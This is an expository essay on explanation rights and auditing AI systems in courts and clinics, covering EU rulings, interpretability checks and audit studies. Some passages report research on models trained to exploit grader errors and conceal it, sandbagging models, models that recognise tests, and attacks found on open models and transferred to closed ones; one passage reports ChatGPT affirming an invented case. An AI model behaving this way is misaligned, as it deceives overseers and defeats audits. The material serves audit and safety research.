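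The requirement for independent support is a requirement to justify the decision. A judge swayed by the score could meet it by writing down other good reasons, perhaps sincerely.

### The credit score that didn't match its explanation

The EU's top court has gone further towards requiring a true account of what caused a decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that the real assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. If so, the explanation she received was both unfaithful and not very plausible.

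The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles her to learn which of her data the company used and how. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". A convincing description of some other calculation therefore wouldn't comply. The company must also explain any difference between the real result and the one it reported to her.

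The explanation must also be intelligible. Providing the algorithm or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. A full attribution graph would presumably fail for the same reason.

The Court suggested telling the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A company can work that out by altering the data and running the system again, without studying the system's layers. The company can still be selective in what it tells her. It might say that a higher income would have got her the contract but leave out that a different postcode would have too.

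A company can't refuse to explain merely by invoking trade secrets. It has to give the protected information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see. The expert in Vienna had wanted the customer to receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not make disclosing all of these a general requirement.

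This right applies only to individuals and only to fully automated decisions. A company that lost a trade-secret dispute couldn't use it, and in most cases neither could a person whose case a human judge decided with the assistant's help. But in 2023 the same Court held that a credit score can itself count as the decision when a lender relies heavily on it, so the right could also apply if judges routinely approved whatever the assistant proposed.

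### Article 86 and its awkward date

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that people make with the help of AI. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the organisation using certain high-risk systems for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

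The relevant list of high-risk uses includes the administration of justice and the triage of emergency patients. A court using the trade-secret assistant could therefore owe an explanation, but a law firm using it to advise a client probably wouldn't.

The text doesn't expressly require the explanation to match the model's computation. A court might try to comply by saying that the assistant drafted an assessment, that a judge reviewed it and that the decision depended on weak security. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues for a more demanding reading. It calls for official guidelines requiring explanations to let people recognise discrimination and breaches of the Act, so that they can complain. It quotes the law professor Margot Kaminski's argument that other legal rights determine what transparency has to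 reveal. Someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors counted. On that reading, an explanation that left out a discriminatory factor would not comply, but this is a campaign group's proposal and no court has adopted it.

It's not entirely clear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026 (FPF, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the uses that Article 86 covers. The postponement doesn't mention the separate chapter that contains Article 86, so on a plain reading the article has applied since August 2026.

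However, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so an organisation could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027. The amended Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities, though, must comply by August 2030. Someone who asks a court for an explanation today may first have to argue about whether Article 86 applies to the system yet.

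An affected person has no right to inspect a model's internal states under Article 86, the Austrian ruling or *Loomis*. The Austrian ruling comes closest, because a company may have to show a regulator or court information that it calls secret. It is an open question what that information would include for a large language model, since the model's weights alone would explain almost nothing.

### Does interpreting the law require a causal account?

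In *Can AI Really 'Interpret' the Law?*, a post on the University of Bristol Law School's blog, Janeček argues that legal interpretation by a language model needs more than these rules demand. Lawyers have accepted methods for working out what a legal text means, but not for judging a model's use in that work. Janeček concludes that a model's interpretations can be methodically reliable only with a "robust causal theory" of how the model operates, and that high benchmark scores aren't enough. Janeček looks to research on models' internal mechanisms to help provide that theory.

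This argument would be weak in medicine. Doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, so they prescribed it for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked. The argument is stronger in law because, as Janeček says, no ground truth defines the right interpretation. A benchmark can measure how often a model agrees with courts or lawyers, but the model could be using a shortcut to reach that agreement.

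Although a causal account could show that the assistant reached a reading on bad grounds, it couldn't establish that a reading is good, because the ground truth would still be missing. For example, it might show that the assistant's reading of "reasonable steps" came from the purpose of the statute and two precedents, and not from the letterhead. Lawyers would then have to decide whether the purpose and the precedents support that reading.

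Janeček also asks for certainty about how an interpretation came about. Attribution graphs fall well short of that for most prompts. Anyone who accepts the argument should probably conclude that a model's interpretations aren't yet reliable enough to have any authority of their own.

Janeček proposes a smaller role for models. Given the rule "no vehicles in the park", a lawyer might suggest that it bans all motorised transport, everything on wheels except wheelchairs, or anything that can carry people or goods. The model would then estimate how closely each reading matches the rule, given how a particular community uses the words. Janeček calls this step evaluation and leaves interpretation to people. But the reading that best matches the language may not be the best one in law, since it could easily ban ambulances from the park.

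### Nobody inspects a judge's mind

Janeček grants that lawyers' "internal mental processes" aren't what matters, because lawyers have to persuade others with arguments. One could object that a model shouldn't face a test that judges are spared. American law gives human decision-makers fairly strong protection from such scrutiny. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that lawyers should never have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he reached a decision, and compared his position to a judge's.

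The reasons for protecting judges from questions about their private thoughts don't apply to a model. Judges who expected such questions might decide more timidly, but a model has no judicial independence to protect. Questioning is also a poor way to find out what moved a person, because the person may not know. Testers can run better experiments on a model, such as running the same file twice with the law firms swapped, or changing one internal state and leaving the rest alone.

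The protection also has exceptions. US courts can allow questions about an official's reasoning after a strong showing of bad faith, and Foster won by using the prosecutors' private notes.

The objection holds against requiring a trace for every legal output. If a judge has read the file and can defend the reasons, it hardly matters whether a clerk or an assistant first suggested them. But the objection fails when a party has specific grounds for suspecting an improper influence. That party could start by asking for a run with the letterheads removed, which takes little effort. A trace becomes worthwhile when the suspected cue is spread through the file and nobody can remove it cleanly.

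### What judges would need from a system

Linna and Linna (2025), in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, start from the judge's work and ask what a system would have to do to be a reliable reasoning tool. Every step must be open to justification and control by the parties, higher courts and the public. The table lists several of the tasks they describe and adds ways to check a system's performance.

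| Task | Check without internal access | What internal evidence might add |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the law in force when the events happened | Change the dates in a case with a known answer | Very little |
| Separate a precedent's binding rule from passing remarks | Compare with lawyers' readings | Whether a passing remark drove the result |
| Apply open terms such as "reasonable" | Read the argument and vary the facts | Which facts counted, but not whether they should have |
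| Apply the burden of proof when evidence runs out | Remove evidence and see whether the system calls the point unproven | Signs of uncertainty missing from the answer |
| Let both sides challenge the process | Disclose the prompt and the model | A trace that both sides can dispute |

Internal evidence is probably most useful for checking whether a system applies the burden of proof. If neither side can prove whether the plaintiff restricted access to its files, a judge has to rule against the side that carried the burden on that point. A system that guesses whether access was restricted, and writes a confident paragraph, has not applied that rule. Linna and Linna suggest calculating confidence from the scores a model gives to its output words, but warn that this works less well as answers get longer and may reflect biases in the training data. A probe for uncertainty might work better, though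 someone would have to test it on legal files.

Small changes in a prompt can change the output, so they argue that, under the right to be heard, the prompt becomes evidence that the other side should be able to see. They also argue that choosing a model resembles an expert witness's choice of instrument. A court that relied on a trace would have to treat it the same way, since the choice of features and the pruning could also affect what the trace shows.

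Linna and Linna call for "auditable decision chains" that show how a system weighed arguments and counterarguments. This could mean a written argument that a judge can follow or a record of what caused the output, and a system could provide one without the other. None of the eight technical remedies they review involves reading a model's middle layers. Linna and Linna recommend using AI for simple, repetitive cases and as a sparring partner for experts in complex ones. The duties of a judge haven't changed since August 2025, though some of the paper's claims about what models can't do are probably out of date.

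### Invented citations

Invented citations, a common failure of legal AI, can be caught by searching a legal database, without tracing what caused the output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. The airline's lawyers looked for the decisions and couldn't find them.

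The best-known error rates for specialist legal research tools date from 2024, when Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. They counted both false statements and claims that the cited source didn't support, so these figures are not rates of invented cases. The products and their underlying models have changed since, so the figures shouldn't be used as the error rate of a tool on sale in late 2026.

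A court or law firm can measure the rate of invented cases for itself. It could ask a tool 300 varied questions, pick one citation at random from each answer and look it up. If all 300 cases exist, the 3/n rule puts the share of invented citations below about 1% for questions of that kind. Checking whether each case supports the claim it is cited for takes longer, because a lawyer has to read the case.

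## Checks an internal trace must pass before it counts as evidence

No database lists the correct internal trace for an answer, so auditors can't check a trace by looking it up, as they could a citation. They can only run tests that a wrong trace would probably fail. The table lists nine such tests in the order an auditor would run them, with the false conclusion each one guards against.

| Step | False conclusion it guards against |
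|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and what would refute it | Whatever turned up is what the auditor was looking for |
| 2. Compare the readout with simple methods on unseen patients or cases | The model computes a concept, when the wording alone gives it away |
| 3. Intervene, with matched controls | The model uses a concept because a probe can read it |
| 4. Repeat with new samples and another feature dictionary | A quirk of the tool is a fact about the model |
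| 5. Predict the answers to new cases | An account that fits old cases explains the model |
| 6. Report which cases and patient groups the traces cover | What holds for the traceable cases holds for everyone |
| 7. Have experts name features without seeing the answers | A feature means whatever the answer suggests |
| 8. Repeat after any change of model, prompt or source documents | Evidence about the old system applies to the new one |
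| 9. Plant known faults and see whether auditors find them | Finding nothing means that nothing is wrong |

Suppose a clinic connects the triage assistant to patients' records, and the vendor claims that the assistant doesn't ignore recorded drug allergies. A patient writes that a walk-in centre has given her amoxicillin, and asks whether to take it with food. Normally the question could wait until the next day. But if her record lists an allergy to penicillin, the message is urgent, because amoxicillin is a penicillin and somebody should reach her before she takes it.

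### A claim that could turn out false

The claim that an assistant "doesn't ignore" drug allergies is too vague to test. A more precise version is that when a message names a drug and the record lists an allergy to that family of drugs, the assistant represents the conflict internally, and this representation raises the urgency level. The auditor then writes down what would refute the claim, such as a probe for the conflict doing no better than counting words, or the urgency staying the same in more than one case in twenty when the representation is removed.

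Researchers should fix the rule for checking a reported problem before they see any results. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra look for problems in 32 small models that predict how patients fare after a stroke. Before any run, they set a rule for deciding whether a reported problem was real. They expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 60% of the 1,089 checkable ones did. On review, they found that most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to pass, and that only 15% of the checkable reports had no basis they could find. Both figures are useful, but if the rule hadn't been set in advance, readers might have seen only the 15%.

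The auditor next trains a probe to detect the conflict and tests it on new patients, since new messages from the same patients aren't enough. A patient with a penicillin allergy may write to the clinic ten times, and a probe trained on five of her messages could identify the patient instead of the conflict.

The test also has to defeat simple word counting, which did nearly as well as the probes on the trade-secret passages. Crossing two drugs with two allergies achieves this. Co-trimoxazole is an antibiotic that contains a sulfonamide, so the four combinations are:

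| | Record lists penicillin allergy | Record lists sulfonamide allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Message mentions amoxicillin | Conflict | No conflict |
| Message mentions co-trimoxazole | No conflict | Conflict |

If the rest of the text is the same, a method that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights computes

score = a(drug) + b(allergy)

The AUC depends on four comparisons, each between a conflict and a non-conflict. If the method gives "penicillin" more weight than "sulfonamide", it ranks the two amoxicillin cases correctly and the two co-trimoxazole cases wrongly. If it gives "penicillin" less weight, the reverse happens. The weights for the two drugs also get one comparison right and one wrong. The method therefore always gets two of the four comparisons right, and its AUC is exactly 0.5. A probe that does much better must be using something the model computed by combining the message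 with the record.

Lawyers could build similar pairs for the trade-secret assistant. For example, "The plaintiff locked its files and the defendant left its files open" and "The defendant locked its files and the plaintiff left its files open" contain the same words, but only the first helps the plaintiff.

### Interventions with opposite predictions

The auditor can test whether the conflict affects the urgency level by saving the assistant's activations for the penicillin allergy and patching them into runs where the record lists a sulfonamide allergy. If the claim is right, the amoxicillin message should become more urgent and the co-trimoxazole message less urgent. A patch that only pushed the assistant towards "urgent" would make both messages more urgent.

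The auditor should still add controls like the four that Vaidyanathan and colleagues designed for disease groups. For allergies, these could include random changes of the same size and a patch from a record that lists a latex allergy. The latex patch should lower the urgency of the co-trimoxazole message, because it overwrites the sulfonamide allergy, but it should leave the amoxicillin message unchanged.

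A failed patch doesn't necessarily refute the claim, because the auditor may have chosen the wrong layer. The auditor can check by deleting the allergy from the record, running the message again and comparing the answers. If the urgency drops, the assistant was using the allergy and the trace is at fault. If the urgency stays the same, the assistant probably did ignore the allergy, even if a probe can clearly detect it.

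Repeating the analysis with another feature dictionary shows whether the result depends on the dictionary used. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a new sparse autoencoder on II-Medical-8B and compared its directions for the 17 disease groups with those from the parent model's autoencoder. The average cosine similarity was 0.835, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and it was positive for every group. This is good evidence that the directions don't depend on one dictionary, though the test covers only one model.

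The choice of layer can matter as much as the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model with a hidden motive and found that natural language autoencoders trained on a layer just before the middle of the network could reveal the motive. Those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed individual habits but not the motive behind them, so an auditor who used only the later layer would have missed it. Since feature names can score well even on networks with random weights, the auditor should also run the analysis on a randomised copy of the assistant.

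### Predicting answers the auditor hasn't seen

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures an interpretability tool by how much it helps an AI agent predict a model's behaviour, compared with an agent that lacks the tool. The comparison matters because a trace can be correct and still add nothing to what the model's past answers show.

Suppose the traces show that "amoxicillin" and "flucloxacillin" activate a feature for penicillins, but that "Augmentin", a brand name for a drug containing amoxicillin, doesn't. The auditor should predict that the assistant will miss the conflict when patients use the brand name. She writes 100 new messages and records her prediction for each before looking at the assistant's answers. A colleague who has seen the assistant's past answers but no traces makes predictions for the same messages. If she gets 90 right and he gets 85, the traces added five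 correct predictions. If the assistant does miss Augmentin, they have also found a dangerous fault that any clinic can confirm for itself.

A model can be predictable and still be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra wrote formulas that reproduced the stroke models' outputs with an average R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match. It also listed 601 relationships in the sound models that doctors wouldn't expect. Only 11% of these relationships held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of factors. If a trace shows that the assistant treats one allergy as more dangerous than another, the clinic needs medical evidence to judge whether that ranking is correct.

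### Which patients the traces leave out

Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts in Anthropic's work, so an auditor should report how many traces she attempted and how many succeeded, both overall and for each group. Suppose she attempts traces for 400 patients. She gets a usable trace for 216 of the 360 whose records have a structured allergy list, but for only 4 of the 40 whose doctor typed the allergy into a free-text note. The overall success rate is 55%, but the rate for the free-text patients is 10%. The traces therefore provide almost no evidence about the patients whose allergies the assistant is most likely to overlook.

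A method can also lose accuracy when the kind of text changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the directions they had found in hospital discharge summaries to patients' questions without refitting. In the Qwen-family models, the directions kept 45 to 86% of their AUC above chance. A direction with an AUC of 0.90 on the summaries would score between 0.68 and 0.84 on the questions. That's a serious loss for a triage assistant, which mostly reads what patients write.

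### Naming features before seeing the answers

An auditor who knows that the assistant marked a message as urgent will be tempted to call an active feature "penicillin allergy", even if it responds to antibiotics in general. It's safer to give pharmacists texts that activate the feature and texts that don't, and to hide the urgency levels until they have agreed on a name or recorded their disagreement.

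The name then needs testing on texts chosen to expose a mistake. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the ten best features for each disease group and counted how many were active on different kinds of text. All ten were active on full summaries, by design. In the Qwen models, only two or three were active on the bare name of a diagnosis, such as "acute myocardial infarction", and on average fewer than one was active on summaries from a neighbouring group. Almost none responded to sentences about geography or sport. So these features respond more to a clinical narrative than to a disease's name, which testing on full summaries alone wouldn't have revealed. For the allergy feature, useful texts would include the word "penicillin" alone, a record that says "no known allergies", and a record of a shellfish allergy.

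### After an update

Experiments on deliberately biased medical models suggest that old traces may no longer apply after a vendor retrains the assistant, even if its scores on the clinic's answer tests stay the same. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used several training methods to give many versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, one of three biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They then examined versions that showed the intended bias reliably.

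On one question, two versions of a model gave the same biased answer. In one, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "minimal" next to "Asian", which pointed to the cautious treatment. In the other, it showed the reference to the patient's race but not its effect on the treatment. Among the versions with the race bias, those that kept more of their medical accuracy tended to show more relevant words in the lens, but among the versions with a gender bias, those that kept more of their chat quality tended to show fewer. An auditor therefore can't assume that retraining will leave the internal evidence intact, or predict whether the lens will show more or fewer relevant words afterward.

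A change outside the model can matter just as much. If the clinic starts giving the assistant a summary of each record instead of the record itself, the software that writes the summary may leave out the allergy. The patient would then be in danger even if every trace of the assistant were accurate. The auditor has to repeat the tests starting from the original record, or at least the answer tests.

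### Planted faults

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if the auditors would have noticed a fault. To test this, researchers train a known fault into a copy of the model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to look for it. The vendor of the triage assistant could train several copies to treat drug conflicts as routine whenever the allergy appears in free text, then mix them with copies without the fault and send them all to the auditors.

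Two numbers come out of this. The share of faulty copies that the auditors catch determines how much a clean report is worth, and so does the share of sound copies that they wrongly accuse:

odds of a fault after a clean report = odds before × (share of faulty copies missed ÷ share of sound copies cleared)

Suppose the clinic initially puts the chance that the assistant ignores some allergies at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. If the auditors catch 90% of the faulty copies and wrongly flag 30% of the sound ones, a clean report lowers the odds to 0.25 × 0.1 ÷ 0.7, a chance of about 3%. If they catch only 35% of the faulty copies, the chance after a clean report is still 19%.

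The planting takes some care. A copy that has lost its general ability is a poor stand-in for a working product, and Wang and colleagues found that common training methods do such damage. They recommend training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then blending the result with the original model:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_faulty

Here W is the model's weights. In one model with an age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, and moving back towards the original model restored medical accuracy.

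#### The hidden-objective audit

The best-known exercise of this kind is Anthropic's hidden-objective audit of 2025. Researchers trained a Claude model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the automated graders that score models during training. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the listed biases included a liking for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. To succeed, auditors had to work out that the model's odd habits all came from exploiting the graders' errors.

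*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. A single AI agent did worse, succeeding in 13% of runs in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. It often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to success.

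This is only qualified support for internal access, because the sparse autoencoder helped only when its own training data included the documents about the invented study. It may have worked mainly as another way of searching for them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one on general text, it didn't reliably help. As an earlier section described, their natural language autoencoder did help, though it was also trained on general text. But agents using it without access to the training data still missed the cause in at least 85% of runs. This last result is the closest to a hospital's position, since a hospital would rarely have the vendor's training data.

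#### Internal tools against better questions

*AuditBench* is a broader test made up of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open-weight model. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

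With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were ones that had another model write many varied prompts, which raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0% without any access to activations. The results for internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models:

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confessing | Average effect of internal tools, compared with chat alone |
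|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| From example conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| From example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

The agent was part of the problem. In one case, features pointed to programming competitions, a good clue that the model was cheating on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a better agent might get more out of the same tools. But it would presumably also ask better questions, so the gap might not close.

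The medical results are just as uneven. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent investigate 163 of their biased models, starting from ten answers that showed the bias. All three internal tools helped it identify the race bias, which was the easiest to find. For the age bias, steering the model towards honesty lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. The agent did best without internal tools when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias openly.

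#### Accusing sound models

Neither study can show how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model, because every audited model had a planted fault. An agent allowed ten guesses can also make nine wrong ones without penalty.

Liu and Yang did include sound models. They took eight models trained on data from real stroke patients and made three faulty copies of each. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients by one unit of log-odds, which turns a true risk of 50% into 27%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra could only submit imaginary patients and see the predictions. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same copy, which had the smallest reversed effect.

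It also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on sound models. In the faulty copies, the planted fault nearly always came first in its list. In the sound models, the first item passed the check in only 6 runs, and in 11 runs the researchers could find no basis for it. A reader who assumed the top item was a real fault would usually be right about a faulty model but often wrong about a sound one, and wouldn't know which kind she had.

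The near-perfect detection is also somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a program written for these faults found all 24. The three runs on each copy always agreed, so the result rests on 24 tests, not 72.

People make false accusations too. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team looking for models that hid their abilities accused all three sound models in the first round and classified only one of the five models correctly. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), the models made no effort to hide their faults, and a person working with an automated auditor sorted all five correctly by testing their answers. The automated auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three faulty models, because clear examples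 of misconduct got lost among thousands of transcripts. Missed allergies could easily get lost in the same way, because they would barely affect an average over all messages.

*Would this change your answer?* points out that it is unclear how far any of this carries over to natural faults. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make planted faults easier to find. A shortcut the assistant learned gradually from years of clinic records may be more spread out across the model. An audit's success with planted faults is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of its success with natural ones, and failure to find even a planted fault is a good reason not to rely on the audit.

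### When most alarms are false

A probe that passes these tests could also run as an alarm while the assistant is in use. Suppose 60 of 1,000 messages contain a hazard, and the alarm has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| No hazard | 94 | 846 | 940 |
| Total | 148 | 852 | 1,000 |

Only 54 of the 148 alarms are right, or about 36%. In general,

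share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × share with a hazard) ÷ (sensitivity × share with a hazard + (1 − specificity) × share without one)

The result depends heavily on how common hazards are. In the study of missed hazards described earlier, 6% of the real patient messages contained a hazard, the same share as in this example, but 66% of the physician-written cases did. On a test set with the same share of hazards as the physician-written cases, the same alarm would be right about 95% of the time. Its sensitivity, specificity and AUC could be identical in both settings, so the clinic could not detect the difference from those measures.

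An alarm that is right 36% of the time can still be useful, because a nurse who reads only the 148 messages it flags, instead of all 1,000, will find 54 of the 60 hazards. But a single alarm is weak evidence that something is wrong with a particular message, so a lawyer or hospital investigator shouldn't treat it as a finding.

Allergy conflicts are probably much rarer than hazards in general. If there are 30 in 10,000 messages, the same alarm would catch 27 of them and raise 997 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of alarms would be right. For half of the alarms to be right, the specificity would have to be about 99.7%. By the 3/n rule, a test would need more than 1,000 harmless messages with no false alarms to show this.

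A second test can help if it makes different mistakes. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms in the table and 10% of the false ones, about 49 true alarms and 9 false ones remain, so 84% are right. Two probes on the same activations would probably share many of their errors. For allergies, the clinic has a much better second test: a program that compares the drugs named in the message with the allergy list. This program doesn't need the assistant's activations. An internal alarm is worth adding only if it catches conflicts the program misses.

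### What published work has done, and what needs the weights

No medical or legal study discussed here has completed the whole procedure. The table lists the closest work for each step and what a hospital or court could do if it can't obtain a product's weights.

| Step | Closest medical or legal work | Without the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and refutation | Liu and Yang fixed their judging rules before any run | Possible |
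| 2. Baselines on unseen cases | Vaidyanathan and colleagues split the data by patient; Zhang and Ashley compared their probes with word counts | Only the word counts |
| 3. Interventions with controls | Vaidyanathan and colleagues, with incomplete results for two controls; none in the trade-secret study | Only changes to the input |
| 4. New samples, another dictionary | A second dictionary for one medical model; redrawn samples for one legal model | Only new samples of answers |
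| 5. Predictions on new cases | Vaidyanathan and colleagues predicted clinicians' preferences, with weak overall results | Possible if the vendor supplies the traces |
| 6. Coverage | Tests on a second kind of medical text, but no count of traceable patients | Only from the vendor's figures |
| 7. Blind naming | Zhang and Ashley hid the labels of passages, not of features | Possible if the vendor supplies the texts |
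| 8. Repetition after changes | None as a routine check | Only the answer tests |
| 9. Planted faults | Wang and colleagues; Liu and Yang | Only if the vendor trains the copies |

Legal work has the larger gaps. Nobody has yet intervened on the trade-secret factors and watched a legal assessment change.

A hospital that buys access to a commercial model usually sends in text and gets text back, so it can't patch an activation, train a probe or fit a dictionary. It may not know when the vendor has changed the model, whereas a hospital that runs a downloaded model can check that the file is the same. A court faces similar limits unless it can get access to the model for an expert. The expert would then need the exact version that produced the disputed output, with the same prompt and documents.

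The hospital can still keep some control if the vendor runs the internal tests. It can write the allergy cases itself and keep the correct answers and its own predictions sealed until the vendor has handed over the traces. An independent laboratory working on the vendor's premises would be better, because the hospital otherwise has to trust that the vendor tested the model it sells and reported every run.

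Lack of access to a system's weights matters less when the system is simpler. Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small neural networks, and its formulas reproduced the networks only slightly better than when it had queries alone (average R² of 0.951 versus 0.947). Those networks take 25 facts about a patient, so an auditor can vary each one and many of their combinations. The triage assistant accepts any patient message and any doctor's record, which allows far too many inputs for any list of queries to cover.

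## Whether internal evidence should decide if a system may be used

A clinic deciding whether to switch on the triage assistant will have several kinds of incomplete evidence, such as answer tests, a few traces, the vendor's paperwork and a plan for catching mistakes later. Internal evidence could be necessary, so that nobody may use a system without it. It could be sufficient, so that a good enough trace would justify using the system on its own. Or it could be just one useful kind of evidence among several.

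### The case for giving auditors internal access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need access to more than a system's answers. They distinguish four kinds of access, which the table applies to the triage assistant.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could learn about the midnight shortcut |
|---|---|---|
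| Black-box | Answers to inputs she chooses | Whether changing the hour changes the urgency level |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Whether the hour shifts the probabilities without changing the level |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain | Which internal states carry the hour to the answer |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, the developer's own tests | Whether most midnight messages in the training data were urgent |

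Their central argument is that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about untested inputs without further assumptions. The 3/n rule, for example, assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. Queries can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but understanding the computation could provide evidence that a whole class of faults is absent.

Casper and colleagues illustrate this with a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against such flattery than any set of sample conversations. But a model would rarely pass this test. If a patient's insurance status is in the record, for example, some probe will almost certainly find it in the activations, whether or not the assistant uses it.

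Their argument about searching for failures is stronger. With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model furthest towards a mistake. This works for text, though it is harder than for images because words can't change by tiny amounts. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running this kind of search on an open model and then trying the results on the closed models. An auditor could use the same technique to look for descriptions of heart attacks that the triage assistant ranks as routine. Anyone could then confirm the fault by entering the description, without having to trust an interpretation of the activations.

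Vendors worry that auditors will leak their models, which is a reason to control access but a weak reason to refuse it. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can work through a restricted interface or in a secure room at the vendor's offices, under confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities.

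*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. It argues that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee now looks weaker, because a model that can recognize a test may behave differently during it. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

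All this supports giving independent auditors internal access, at least for systems that could do serious harm, but not refusing every system that lacks a successful trace. An auditor with full access may still find nothing useful, since attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. In *AuditBench*, the best tools for finding planted faults didn't use activations. And the quickest way to find the midnight shortcut would probably be to count the urgent messages in the training data by hour.

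### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the more radical proposal of using models simple enough to need no separate explanation. A separate explanation can't match a complicated model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader can't tell which.

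Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the risk tool in the *Loomis* case, which uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced a model that was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person meets any of these conditions, and otherwise predicts no arrest:

- is male and aged 18 to 20
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
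- has more than three prior offences

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the list gains a rule only if the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

A list like this would have settled the dispute in *Loomis* over how the tool used gender, because anyone can see that being male counts only between the ages of 18 and 20. Short lists also make clerical mistakes less likely. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, the chance that a form has at least one is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

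Rudin suggests banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The argument is strongest for data that already comes in meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. The triage assistant takes sentences as input, and no short list of rules could cover all the ways people describe a heart attack. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a fully black-box model, but free-text triage may be one.

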